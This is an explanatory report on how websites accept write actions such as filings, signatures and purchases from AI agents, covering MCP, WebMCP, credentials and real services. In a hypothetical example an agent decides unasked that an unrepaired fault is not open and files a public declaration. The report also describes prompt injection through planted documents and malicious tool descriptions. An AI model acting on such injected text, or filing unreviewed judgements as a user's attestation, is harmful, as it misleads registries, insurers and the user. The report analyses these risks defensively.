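# Websites That Accept Write Actions from AI Agents

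## What happens when an AI agent acts on a website?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal someone has given it. Many of those steps happen on websites. An agent may look up a train time or compare prices, and it may also book a ticket, sign a rental agreement, post a review or send a form to a government office. These last four are write actions, which are requests that change something on the site. Website owners have handled write actions from people for about three decades, and from ordinary programs for nearly as long. With an agent, a person sets the goal and the software decides what to submit and when. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the agent provider is the company or person that supplies or runs the agent.

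Developers are increasingly equipping agents to take write actions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools, or functions an agent can call, from public collections between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorted them into tools for perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads from two public software libraries over the period, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The data don't show whether anyone called a tool after downloading it, and software work accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the figures are a better guide to what agents can do than to what they have done on other people's websites.

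### Reading, writing and consequences

Browsers and web servers exchange messages in HTTP, the web's basic protocol, and every request specifies a method. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, calls a method safe if it leads to a read-only operation. The safe methods include GET, which fetches a page, but not DELETE or POST, which usually carries a submitted form. A server may still log a GET request or count the visit, but the sender has not asked for any change.

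By convention, GET requests read data and POST requests change it, but the application has to follow that convention. On a badly written site, a GET request can alter a record, so an agent that follows a link just to read a page can change data. Some search forms also use POST without changing anything. To list a site's write actions, its owner therefore has to check what the application does with each request.

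Many write actions, such as adding an item to a shopping basket, hardly matter. A write action is consequential if it binds someone, costs money, enters a record that other people rely on, or is hard to undo. Consequential actions often meet more than one of these conditions, and some can be only partly undone. For example, a registry can remove a false entry, but that doesn't change the premium an insurer has already based on it.

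Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents running on the company's Claude models and classed 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified each call separately and could not see what the systems of Anthropic's customers did afterwards. Counting by calls also makes irreversible actions look rarer than counting by tasks would, because an agent may make fifty harmless calls before the one that files the form.

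### Three ways for an agent to act

An agent can use the same web page that people use. It receives a screenshot or the accessibility tree (the structured outline of a page that browsers produce for screen readers) and responds with clicks and typing. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP*, a page of Google's developer documentation, calls this actuation and notes that the agent may misinterpret the page at every step. The method is attractive because it works on old or proprietary software that nobody has adapted for agents, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes.

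A site can instead declare tools, each with a name, a text description and a fixed input format. It can do this through MCP, an open standard for tools on a server, or WebMCP, a draft browser interface for tools on a web page. *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stamp collector's database with a page that already has a form for adding a stamp. The developer declares a tool called "add-stamp" that takes a name, a description, a year and, optionally, the address of an image, and runs the same function as the form's submit button. In another example, the developer has written a confirmation box into a tool for buying a product, so the purchase goes ahead only after the user clicks OK.

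The remaining route is for the agent to skip the page and write a short program that sends a request straight to an endpoint, an address on the server that accepts requests from software. A documented set of endpoints is an API. The agent has to work out the right address and request format itself, from documentation or by trial and error.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares the three kinds of agent on 729 office tasks across three business platforms, one of which belongs to the researchers' employer, ServiceNow. The researchers ran each kind of agent on the same four language models and checked the state of the system afterwards.

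| Way of acting | Tasks completed (range over four models) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Working the page | 69–80% | $0.43–3.97 |
| Calling declared tools | 33–39% | $0.11–0.58 |
| Sending requests directly | 73–79% | $0.09–1.22 |

Agents did badly with declared tools, mostly because the tool catalogues were incomplete. On the ServiceNow platform, agents had 83 narrow tools and finished fewer than one task in five. On ERPNext, a business management system, they had seven general tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting any kind of record. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they finished 56% of tasks there. Bechard and colleagues used existing tool collections without extending them, and they attribute the results to those collections, not to MCP itself.

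In one test, three agents had to order an iPad Pro from a company catalogue. The agent using declared tools found the item but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead. The agent working through the web page was confused by an embedded frame and never finished. The agent sending requests directly made formatting errors and tried addresses that did not exist, but it eventually placed the order at roughly a tenth of the page-working agent's cost. The first two attempts count as failures, but for the site's operator the support ticket is also a write action that nobody requested. The third agent succeeded by trial and error, which would be riskier if the task were to submit a legal filing.

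Other comparisons favour structured access more clearly, though mostly for reading. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025), agents that used site interfaces or a prebuilt index of pages scored an average of 9 points higher on F1 than an agent browsing ordinary pages. F1 combines the share of the right answers that an agent found with the share of its answers that were right. The gap was widest on product searches with clear requirements.

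Researchers disagree about which route site owners should build for. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) argues for declared operations and addresses the objections that better models make clicking practical, that the web is too varied to cover with declared operations, and that the forces limiting public APIs will limit these too. It replies that unusual requests mostly break down into recurring operations such as search and checkout, that coverage can grow with use, and that a site can keep its consent steps. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) goes further and proposes a new kind of interface, because web pages are designed for human visitors and APIs for developers. The objection about better models looks fairly strong given results from Bechard and colleagues, in which agents working the page finished about as many tasks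 as agents sending requests directly, but cost more. A site that declares tools should probably expect agents on its ordinary pages as well.

### The example filing

Suppose a small firm must file a safety declaration every year with a public registry, where insurers and customers look it up. In the declaration, the firm gives its registration number, the year and a director's name, and states that it has inspected its equipment and has no open faults. The declaration is an attestation, a recorded statement by an identified party that something is true or has been done.

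The director tells the agent to file this year's declaration. The firm is the user, and the director acts on its behalf. The company that sells the firm its subscription to the agent is the agent provider. The registry runs the site.

The agent provider's software passes the instruction to a language model, which proposes a next step. The software carries out that step and sends the result back to the model, which proposes another. At first the agent only reads, starting with the registry's guidance and then the firm's inspection reports. One report notes a worn guard on a machine, with a replacement part on order. The director never said whether this counts as an open fault, and the agent decides that it does not.

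The agent then submits the filing. If it uses the web page, it ticks the boxes and presses the button, and the browser sends a POST request. If the registry has declared a tool for filing, the agent supplies the number, the year and the statements as inputs, and the registry's own code handles the submission. If the agent sends the request directly, it builds the POST itself and bypasses any warning that exists only on the page. In each case, the registry's server receives a set of values and a credential that authenticates the sender. The server checks the credential and the format of the fields, writes a dated entry to its database and returns a receipt number. The agent then reports back to the director.

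The entry records that the firm declared no open faults. Unless the registry is set up to record more, the entry doesn't show that software made the judgement about the guard or that the director never saw the question.

### Credentials and injected text

On pages made for people, the usual credential is a session. When the director signs in, the server returns a session ID in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores. The browser sends the ID with each later request, and the server treats those requests as the director's. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* warns that someone who steals the ID can impersonate the signed-in user. An agent working in the director's own browser can use the session without stealing the ID, because the browser sends the same ID with the agent's requests.

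An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, the key identifies the calling application but not the person using it, and a stolen key works until its owner revokes or replaces it. If the agent provider used one key for all its customers, the registry could identify the provider's product from the key, but not the firm that was filing.

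OAuth lets an application access someone's account without their password. The director signs in at the registry and approves the agent's request, and the registry issues the agent an access token, a string that represents this delegation of limited authority. The token has a lifetime and a scope, the list of actions it permits. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, gives read-only access as an example of a scope and makes the server that holds the data responsible for enforcing the scope. The registry could issue a token that lets the agent file declarations but not replace the firm's directors. An agent with the password could do both, and the director could shut it out only by changing the password.

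To make a public-key signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a value from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the value, and the check fails if the signed parts have been altered. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) describes how to do this for web requests, and Web Bot Auth, a draft standard by which automated software identifies itself to sites, builds on it. The signature covers only chosen parts of a request. It cannot directly cover the body, which would normally contain the declaration, so the signer has to add a digest (a short fingerprint of the body) and sign that. Without the signed digest, someone could change the words "no open faults" and the signature would still be valid.

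Credentials don't help when the agent has followed the wrong instructions. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it and follow it as if it came from the user. In the filing, it could sit in an inspection report that a contractor emailed to the firm. If the agent followed that text, the registry would receive a request from the expected agent, with a valid token for the right firm, but with false contents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes the weakness to how language models work. They predict the next piece of text from the text so far, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, but the NCSC considers it very possible that nobody will ever do the same for prompt injection.

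### Three meanings of "signing"

A cryptographic signature on a request is calculated from parts of the message using a secret key. It shows that something with access to the key processed those parts, though a person may not have read them.

An electronic signature on a document is a legal act. *Title 15* of the U.S. Code defines it as an electronic sound, symbol or process, attached to or logically associated with a record, that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A typed name can qualify, even without cryptography. The statute's definition of a person includes individuals, corporations, government agencies and other legal entities. It uses a separate term, "electronic agent", for a program that initiates an action or responds to records without an individual's review at the time.

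Someone who signs a petition or an open letter states their support for it, usually without taking on a legal obligation. The list of names is worth something only if readers can believe that real people chose to be on it.

The filing could involve two kinds of signature. The agent provider's software might sign the request cryptographically, while the director's typed name serves as the electronic signature on the declaration. The cryptographic signature could pass every check even if the director never meant to sign the declaration.

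### Four questions about the filing

The registry has four questions to answer about the declaration it has received.

1. Which software sent it? A cryptographic signature or an API key can help here. A session ID alone cannot separate the agent from the director's own browser.
2. For whom? The registry needs to connect the request to the firm, and to someone with the authority to file on the firm's behalf.
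3. Did the user want exactly this? A token shows that the director let the agent file declarations, perhaps months ago. It does not show that the director agreed with the answer about the guard. Nor can the registry assume that somebody looked. Among users of Claude Code, a programming agent, Anthropic found that newcomers let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, though the experienced ones also interrupted it more often.
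4. Who answers if it is wrong? Suppose the worn guard injures someone. The director approved no particular wording, the agent provider never saw the machine, and the registry checked only that the fields had the right form. The entry carries the names of the firm and its director.

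## Which actions do websites already offer to agents?

The registry in the example filing doesn't exist, but agents can already send and sign contracts, join public pledges, file tax returns and place orders through real services. Most of the public information about these services comes from the companies that run them. Their documentation is good evidence of what an agent has to send and which credential it needs, but weak evidence of how often agents use the service or how well its safeguards work.

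### Sending an agreement and signing it

An agent can send a document for people to sign, or it can sign the document itself. Vendors sell both as e-signing for agents. If an agent sends the wrong contract, the recipient can still read it and refuse, but if the agent signs it, people may not look at it until there is a dispute.

At least four e-signature services accept actions from AI agents. Sign.com gives each agent its own account, according to Smallpdf's *The eSignature API built for AI agents* (2026), while SaySigned lets agents register and sign by themselves. SignatureAPI's *Tools and Resources* describes an MCP server that lets agents send documents from a customer's account. Tidvis' *E-signing for AI agents* describes a Swedish service that can require signers to identify themselves with BankID, an electronic ID that Swedish banks issue.

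| Service | What the agent sends | Credential | Where a person must act on the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign.com | A document and its signers | API key for the agent's own account | Signing; review before sending is optional |
| SaySigned | Contract text and recipients, then signatures | API key to send; a separate token for each recipient to sign | Nowhere, unless the sender chooses consent by email |
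| SignatureAPI | Documents and recipients | OAuth token from a user's sign-in | Signing, except for "automatic signers"; before sending, only if the agent's software asks |
| Tidvis | A PDF and its signers | OAuth token valid for one hour | Signing, with BankID if the agent requires it |

On Sign.com, the agent's account has its own key, permissions and log, so a customer can tell the agent's actions from an employee's and revoke the agent's access without disturbing other software. Agents probably don't sign contracts themselves, although the company promises a log that separates "agent-initiated signatures from human ones". Its other page, *Like DocuSign, but for your digital workforce*, describes agents that prepare and route contracts and people who review and sign them, and the functions on offer concern sending and tracking.

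SignatureAPI runs an agent's calls in test mode by default, which sends no email and produces documents that aren't binding. To reach real people, the agent has to request live mode, which the server refuses if the user's role doesn't allow it. SignatureAPI's *AI Agents* also advertises human approval before live sends, but that approval depends on the software running the agent. SignatureAPI labels the sending tool as destructive and writes that such tools "should trigger user confirmation in any well-behaved client". It also instructs agents not to use live mode without the user's explicit intent. The documented call has no field for proof of approval, so the server apparently can't distinguish an approved send from an unapproved one.

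The server itself can hold an action until a person approves it. According to Base's *Approval Mode*, which documents agent tools for a cryptocurrency network, every write call returns a link, and the user must open it and approve the action before anything happens. OpenTrain, a hiring platform, holds an agent's requests to hire or pay someone until a person confirms them. Unanswered requests expire after about 72 hours.

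SignatureAPI restricts signing more than sending. A signer normally receives a link by email, and having that link authenticates the signer. In live mode, the server never shows the emailed link to the agent, so an agent that sends a contract to a customer can't use that link to sign as the customer unless it can also read the customer's email.

However, SignatureAPI's *Automatic Signer* describes a way to add a person's signature without emailing them or requiring them to do anything. The sender uploads an image of the signature and states a mandate, such as a power of attorney, and the system places the image on the document. SignatureAPI copies the mandate into its log but does not verify that it is legally sufficient. An agreement can have only automatic signers, in which case it completes at once. The agents' tool for creating agreements takes the same values as the ordinary API, so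 an agent can presumably use this option too.

On the community forum of Docusign, a larger e-signature company, rick.coding (2026) asked in *Is it possible to set up an automatic signature?* whether the API could sign for a recipient who takes no action. A Docusign employee replied that the company does not support signing without human intent, because the signature would be unenforceable. SignatureAPI, however, considers automatic signing generally defensible in the United States if the sender has recorded authority. Docusign has its own MCP server, which was in beta in September 2026. According to Docusign (2026), an agent using the server can act only on agreements that the signed-in user has permission to view.

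SaySigned goes furthest, letting agents create, send and sign agreements without asking the user. An agent supplies a name and a contact email and receives an API key in the reply. The company does tell agents to ask the user before changing their own configuration, and to show the user any payment page.

When an agent sends an agreement through SaySigned, it receives an access token for each recipient who will sign by API. The sender is supposed to pass the tokens on to the signers, but it holds all of them first, and signing requires only the recipient's token and a full name. In the published example, the chief executive of one company and the technology chief of another sign a nondisclosure agreement about a second apart. Anyone can check whether the finished agreement has been altered and when it was completed, but the check can't establish that two separate parties took part. ClawHub,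 a directory of add-on skills for agents, displays a security warning on SaySigned's entry and recommends a review before use.

On Tidvis, an agent can send agreements for signature using a credential that the account holder creates in the account settings. The agent chooses whether each signer must use BankID, which ties the signature to an identified person. If the agent doesn't require BankID, the agreement is weaker, and the user might not notice. Tidvis says agents can sign on a user's behalf, but none of its eight listed tools can sign anything. Sending an agreement uses a credit worth 19 kronor unless the account has a subscription, and the agent can open a checkout to buy more credits.

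Some companies deliberately let agents send documents on their own. In a demonstration by BoldSign, another e-signature vendor, a customer describes a warranty claim to an agent, and the agent sends out the warranty agreement without anyone clicking "send". The customer still has to sign it.

### Pledges and declarations

A public pledge is simpler for a site to accept than a contract, because the site only has to add a name to a list. Two small sites invite agents to sign statements about how people should treat AI agents, and neither appears to verify who is signing.

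Symbiont's *The Pledge Wall* lists organisations and agents that have committed to its Machine Consciousness Pledge. The published example request contains a host name (the signer's web address), an agent name, a justification of 20 to 500 characters and a contact address, but no credential. The entry appears within seconds, too fast for a person to review it. The instructions mention no check that the sender controls the host, though the server may run one. Such a check would be easy to add. For example, the site could ask signers to place a particular file on their host, as companies that issue website certificates commonly do.

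Symbiont, the first signatory, also accepts signatures as proposed changes to a file on GitHub, a code-sharing site. This at least links each signature to a GitHub account. Symbiont calls the wall permanent, so a company listed by mistake might struggle to get its name removed.

Quack Network's *The Agent Declaration* (2026) has seven principles, including that agents should keep a persistent identity and that the human partner bears ultimate responsibility for what the partnership does. Each signature is meant to represent one human and one agent. In March 2026 the page showed two signatures, both from J. Paul Grayson, each with a different agent.

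Quack Network asks agents for a cryptographic signature. In its sample code, a registering agent generates a new pair of keys, fetches the text of the Declaration, signs it and submits the registration. The signature proves that the sender holds the key it just generated, but doesn't connect that key to a person or a company. The listed steps don't include asking the human partner to agree. According to Quack Network, an agent that signs also receives the network's tokens and can message other registered agents. Agents therefore have reasons to sign that are unrelated to the seven principles, so even a long list of signatures would be poor evidence of support for them.

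Agents can also post statements of their own on sites such as Moltbook, a social network built for them.

### Tax returns and official records

The closest real equivalent to the example filing is the service of private companies that submit tax returns for their customers. TaxBandits' *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documents a tool that creates and submits a return in one call. The agent supplies the contents and names the form, such as the 1099-NEC, which American businesses use to report payments to contractors. The tool checks the format first and returns any errors to the agent. Its description doesn't mention approval by a person. The agent can change a return until TaxBandits transmits it, but later changes to a recipient's details don't affect the transmitted return.

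Zenwork advertises an MCP server for its Tax1099 service that files returns with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, in response to conversational commands. Avalara (2026), a tax software company, lists servers for filing returns, paying the tax due, registering for sales tax and managing business licences. The tax agency receives the return from the filing company rather than directly from the agent, and may never learn that software chose the figures.

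The US government's projects for agents give them read access to information. The Government Publishing Office's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* announces a preview of an MCP server that gives language models access to the agency's official documents. U.S. Digital Corps' *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* reports on a pilot that used MCP to retrieve public datasets. An agent could use servers like these to look up the rules for a filing, but not to submit the filing.

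We found no government-run endpoint that accepts tax returns or permit applications from agents, which is weak evidence that none exists. We also don't know whether any public-comment system, which governments use to collect views on proposed rules, accepts comments from agents. Agents may still be able to fill in ordinary web forms on government sites.

### Purchases

Shopify, whose software runs online stores for merchants, has put WebMCP tools on every storefront that uses Liquid, its template language. In August 2026, it announced ten tools, and the one for checkout only took the shopper to the checkout page. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* now lists 17. One new tool changes contact details, delivery and payment, and another places the order after the buyer confirms it. Both work only on eligible checkout pages. If a checkout page offers no tools, the agent has to hand over to the buyer.

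The agent sends structured inputs, such as a product and a quantity, but no login credentials of its own. Shopify's tools act on the shopper's session in the open tab and don't accept authentication tokens. Shopify also asks agents to sign their browser requests with Web Bot Auth, which lets it recognise the agent inside the shopper's session.

The cart tool has a safeguard that other sites could copy. The agent sends a complete list of what the cart should contain. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool leaves the cart alone and returns the current contents. A registry could protect draft declarations the same way, so that an agent could not overwrite a correction the director had just made.

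### How common these endpoints are

Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* names three companies that put WebMCP into live products in August 2026. Shopify added it to Shopify stores, and OpenAI let ChatGPT's desktop browser call a page's tools, including the tools in those stores. OpenAI runs a safety review on every call, and users can turn the feature off.

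The third company, Cloudflare, handles web traffic for site owners and can alter pages before they reach the visitor. Rowe's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* introduces a Cloudflare switch that adds two sets of tools to a site without changing the site's code. One set reads information about where images came from. The other makes the tools of the site's own MCP server available on the page and runs them in the visitor's existing session. The switch therefore gives agents write actions only if the site already has an MCP server that offers them.

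Browser support for WebMCP is narrow. Search Engine Journal reports that Chrome and Edge have trials, that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is neutral, and that WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, is opposed. Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that WebMCP is also not on the formal path to becoming a web standard. Nabors contrasts Shopify, which welcomes shopping agents, with Amazon, which sued the AI company Perplexity over purchases through its browser.

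The broadest outside counts of sites come from Cloudflare, which has an interest in getting sites ready for agents. In April 2026 it scanned the 200,000 most visited domains, leaving out categories such as ad servers. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* (Jesus and Morrison) reports that files announcing a site's MCP server and files listing its APIs together appeared on fewer than 15 sites.

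In *A Developer's Guide to WebMCP*, Nnorukam (2026) gives Cloudflare's figures for 111,076 domains during a week in May. About 122 announced an MCP server, about 167 listed their APIs, and none had WebMCP. Growth from fewer than 15 sites in roughly a month would be remarkable, and a change in how Cloudflare scans might explain part of it. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard by which stores tell agents how to buy from them, was much more common, at 4.4% of domains, or nearly 4,900. Store platforms may account for much of that, since Shopify publishes the necessary file for its merchants.

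These scans can miss many sites. A company may run an MCP server without publishing the file that announces it, and a small site like the Pledge Wall is unlikely to be among the 200,000 most visited. The May figures also predate Shopify's rollout. In July, nekuda checked more than ten Shopify stores by hand, including Reebok and Steve Madden, and found the same tools on all of them (*Shopify Stores are Getting WebMCP*).

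*WebMCP and Agentic Commerce* (Zufelt, 2026) reports that a directory of WebMCP sites had close to 200 entries by August. Many of the stores offered the same ten tools, which Zufelt takes as a sign that they used one vendor's toolkit rather than each deciding separately what to offer. The tool names Zufelt quotes are the ones Shopify uses. The site count therefore largely reflects one platform's default settings, and some merchants may be offering write actions to agents without having chosen to.

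Figures on use are even scarcer. Search Engine Journal found none from OpenAI or Shopify on tool calls, completed tasks or purchases. Nnorukam reported that no outside agent called the three read-only tools on a personal site in 93 days. But the tools relied on a convention that no production browser fully supported, and the 93 days ended in May, three months before ChatGPT's browser could call a page's tools.

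## How does a website tell an agent what it can do?

An agent that opens the registry's website can work out from the page how to file a declaration, as a person would. The registry can spare the agent from guessing by declaring a tool through MCP or WebMCP. Chrome for Developers points out in a demonstration of a booking page that tools have the same structure under both standards. The standards differ in where the tool's code runs, and therefore in whose login it uses.

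### From description to result

Under either standard, a call goes through five steps.

1. The site registers the tool. With MCP, a developer adds it to a program on a server. With WebMCP, code in the web page hands it to the browser.
2. The agent's software reads the list of tools, from the server or from the browser, and passes the names, descriptions and input formats to the language model.
3. The model chooses a tool that seems to fit the user's goal and writes out its name with a value for each input. Nothing has run yet.
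4. The software sends the name and values to the server or the browser, which runs the tool's code.
5. The result comes back, and the model reads it before proposing its next step.

The model doesn't normally see the code behind a tool. It relies on the tool's name and description, so a vague description can lead it to choose the wrong tool, and a malicious one can manipulate what the model does.

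The list of tools can change while the agent works. Google's agent in Chrome rereads a page's tools after each call and sends all of them to the model at every turn, according to *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the June minutes of the group that drafts WebMCP at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The registry's page could therefore wait until the draft declaration is complete to register its filing tool, then withdraw the tool after the filing.

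If a page registers its tools late, an agent may check the list too early and conclude that the site offers none. *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) describes a function, due in Chrome 160, that lets a page request that agents wait up to ten seconds.

### A tool for the example filing

On the registry's page, the WebMCP code for the filing tool might look like this:

```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
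  name: "file_safety_declaration",
  description: "Files the firm's yearly safety declaration. " +
    "The entry is public at once and insurers rely on it. " +
    "Ask the user about any answer you are unsure of.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      registration_number: { type: "string" },
      year: { type: "integer", minimum: 2026, maximum: 2026 },
      director_name: { type: "string" },
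      equipment_inspected: { type: "boolean" },
      no_open_faults: {
        type: "boolean",
        description: "True only if every repair is finished. " +
          "A fault with a part on order is still open."
      }
    },
    required: ["registration_number", "year", "director_name",
      "equipment_inspected", "no_open_faults"]
  },
  annotations: {
    readOnlyHint: false,
    untrustedContentHint: false,
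    consequentialHint: true
  },
  execute: async (input) => submitDeclaration(input)
});
```

`inputSchema` defines the input format, the annotations give hints about the tool's behaviour, and `execute` runs the same function as the page's submit button. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends at most 500 characters for a tool's description, 150 for an input's description and 30 for a name, because longer text may exceed limits that agents impose.

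The description of the last input matters most. In the original filing, the agent decided that a worn guard with a replacement on order was not an open fault. Here the registry has settled that question in the description, and an agent that reads it will probably answer "false". The page's function can then refuse the filing and explain why, so that the agent asks the director a question instead of reporting a receipt number.

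The input format can require a true-or-false answer and limit the year to 2026, but it can't inspect the machine. An agent can also skip the page and send its own request, so the server still has to check every value.

If the director presses stop during a call, the browser notifies the tool's code, which can abandon the request. But if the registry has already written the entry, abandoning the request won't remove it.

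### Server or open page

An MCP server can run on the registry's machines and accept a filing when nobody has the website open. *How to add WebMCP tools to your website for AI agents* explains that WebMCP tools run in an open browser page and disappear when the user closes the tab or moves to another page.

An MCP server also doesn't have access to the director's session on the website. The registry has to issue the agent a credential, such as an OAuth token, and rebuild on the server any user information the page already has. *WebMCP: web pages as tools for agents*, an unofficial guide, presents this duplication as a reason to put tools in the page instead. A tool in the page runs in the director's existing session, and the registry needs no new endpoint or OAuth.

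The session allows everything the director can do on the site, whereas a token can have a narrow scope. Even if the registry offers no WebMCP tool for replacing directors, an agent that can also click can open the page for replacing them and use the form.

The session doesn't identify the agent either. At the group's August meeting, Yoav Weiss, who deploys WebMCP on Shopify's stores, said developers want to know which agents their visitors use and might need something like the label browsers use to identify themselves. W3C's minutes record no decision on this.

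WebMCP is designed for a user and an agent working on the same page, but the user may not be watching the page while the agent acts. Cloudflare, for example, experimentally supports WebMCP in a headless browser, which runs on a server without a visible window. The draft lets a tool ask the user a question during a call. The group agreed to redesign this feature, partly for users who direct their agent from outside the browser (W3C minutes, 11 June).

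### Letting other sites use a tool

Web pages often contain frames that display a page from another site. Browsers keep the two apart by origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. Suppose the firm's accountant runs a portal with the registry's filing page in a frame, and the portal has an agent of its own. By default, that agent can neither see nor call the registry's tools. Klepper and Beaufort describe three permissions that together would let it:

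- The portal has to allow the framed page to register tools at all.
- The registry has to name the portal's origin in the tool's `exposedTo` list.
- The portal has to name the registry's origin in a list called `fromOrigins` when it asks for tools.

The third permission protects the portal from tools it hasn't requested. In May, Reilly Grant asked the W3C group whether a page should have to opt in to receive tools from other origins, some of which could be malicious. The group saw no need for a special rule then, but Chrome's current documentation includes one.

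If the portal's agent calls the filing tool, the tool runs in the registry's page. If the browser lets the framed page use the director's session, the accountant's software can file as the director. Chrome for Developers advises site owners to expose a reading tool only to sites they would share the data with anyway, and a writing tool only to sites they trust to act for the user. The registry might expose a tool that looks up the filing deadline, but not the filing tool.

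These permissions restrict agents that are part of a web page. An agent built into the browser doesn't need them to read the tools, and it can carry information from one site to another. Dominic Farolino, a WebMCP editor at Google, told W3C reviewers in August that no web interface could stop an agent from reading someone's email and entering personal details on the wrong site. Farolino thinks the software that runs the agent has to prevent this.

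### How settled is WebMCP?

WebMCP comes from W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, with editors from Microsoft and Google. It is a Draft Community Group Report, and an early copy says it is neither a W3C Standard nor on the W3C Standards Track, the formal process for making one. In June the group was preparing to move WebMCP to a working group, which can publish standards.

Chrome offers WebMCP as an origin trial, in which site owners sign up to use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) schedules the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimates a release in version 157. Klepper and Beaufort's documentation, last updated on 26 November, still marks WebMCP as a trial, although it describes features for versions 159 and 160. Microsoft has its own trial in Edge, and the registration page lists an expiry date of 17 November 2026.

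Early adopters have had to keep rewriting their code. Nabors recounts that the editors cut two functions in March and, weeks later, replaced a third, which was for withdrawing tools. Then the whole interface moved from `navigator`, the object that represents the browser, to `document`, the one that represents the page, so `navigator.modelContext` became `document.modelContext`. The full title of MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* says that the interface has moved and that most guides are wrong. The specification is still changing, since Lumar, a vendor that checks whether sites are ready for agents, cites a version of 24 November.

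The group decided on 14 May to ask W3C's architecture, security and privacy groups for early reviews, according to W3C's minutes, and approved the formal requests on 25 June. By 20 August, neither the architecture nor the privacy reviewers had officially responded, and the group was about to approach the accessibility and internationalisation reviewers.

The fullest public record is *Incubation* (2026), by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews how new proposals fit the web as a whole. On 26 October the TAG published its current thinking but gave no verdict. It sees the value of WebMCP but is concerned that pages will have functions only agents can reach, and that users may not know which tools exist unless they ask the agent. Some members fear that site owners will lose a reason to build pages that work well with screen readers. The TAG also suggested a new name, such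 as "Tools", because the proposal covers only registering tools and is otherwise unrelated to MCP.

WebKit's team opposes the design. In a passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, the team argues that if agents struggle with a page, its HTML has a gap, and closing it would also help users and screen readers. The team adds that tools wouldn't bring the promised reliability, because the agent still has to interpret a description in ordinary language. The draft itself says there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior".

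WebMCP's supporters reply that even with better HTML, an agent would still have to read the page, act, wait and read again. Idan Levin of nekuda told the TAG that in the company's benchmark, agents working through the page used roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) and took 4 to 5 times as long as agents using WebMCP. Those savings depend on the site declaring the right tools, and the catalogues that Bechard and colleagues tested often lacked them.

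Part of the disagreement concerns a second, declarative version of WebMCP, in which the developer adds labels to an ordinary HTML form and the browser turns the form into a tool. Matthew Atkinson of the TAG asked why the group hadn't started with this version, since forms are more bounded and safer than arbitrary code. Farolino answered that many tasks, such as filtering a list or editing a picture, don't fit a form. He also reported that there had been about 172 million registrations of tools written in code during Chrome's trial, and about 20,000 of declarative ones.

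That count is weaker evidence than it appears because a page can register its tools again each time it loads, so a few large platforms could account for most of the total. Atkinson has the better argument for the registry, because the registry's declaration is already a form and the declarative version would let the director and the agent work from the same fields.

The design may still change. In August, Farolino reported that Mozilla, another browser maker, particularly supported the version for tools written in code. In October, Farolino wrote that the editors were working with Mozilla on changes that would gain its support.

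### Hints and their defaults

Descriptions are written for the model. Hints are simple labels that the software around the model can handle with a fixed rule, such as asking the user before running any tool that can change data. MCP introduced four hints in March 2025, and WebMCP has three of its own.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Value for the filing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP `readOnlyHint` | Changes nothing | False | False |
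| MCP `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | True | False |
| MCP `idempotentHint` | Safe to call again with the same inputs | False | False, unless the registry ignores duplicates |
| MCP `openWorldHint` | Deals with outside parties | True | Arguable |
| WebMCP `readOnlyHint` | Changes nothing | False | False |
| WebMCP `untrustedContentHint` | Returns content the site doesn't vouch for, such as reviews | False | False |
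| WebMCP `consequentialHint` | Has significant, real-world or irreversible effects | False | True |

WebMCP has one further label, `debugging`, which marks tools for developers so that ordinary agents can ignore them.

By default, an MCP client, the part of the agent's software that connects to MCP servers, should assume that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and reaches outside parties. WebMCP's defaults are less consistently cautious. They treat an unlabelled tool as one that changes something, but treat the change as inconsequential and the output as trustworthy.

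In Klepper and Beaufort's sample output, a tool whose developer never set `consequentialHint` appears with the value "false", so an agent can't tell whether the developer marked the tool as harmless or forgot to label it. If the registry left the hint unset, its tool for filing a declaration would have the same labels as a tool for adding an item to a shopping basket.

MCP's own hints don't suit the filing well either. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog advises developers to set `destructiveHint` to false for operations that only add something. A declaration only adds an entry, so a registry that followed this advice would make its filing tool look less destructive than if it had left the hint out.

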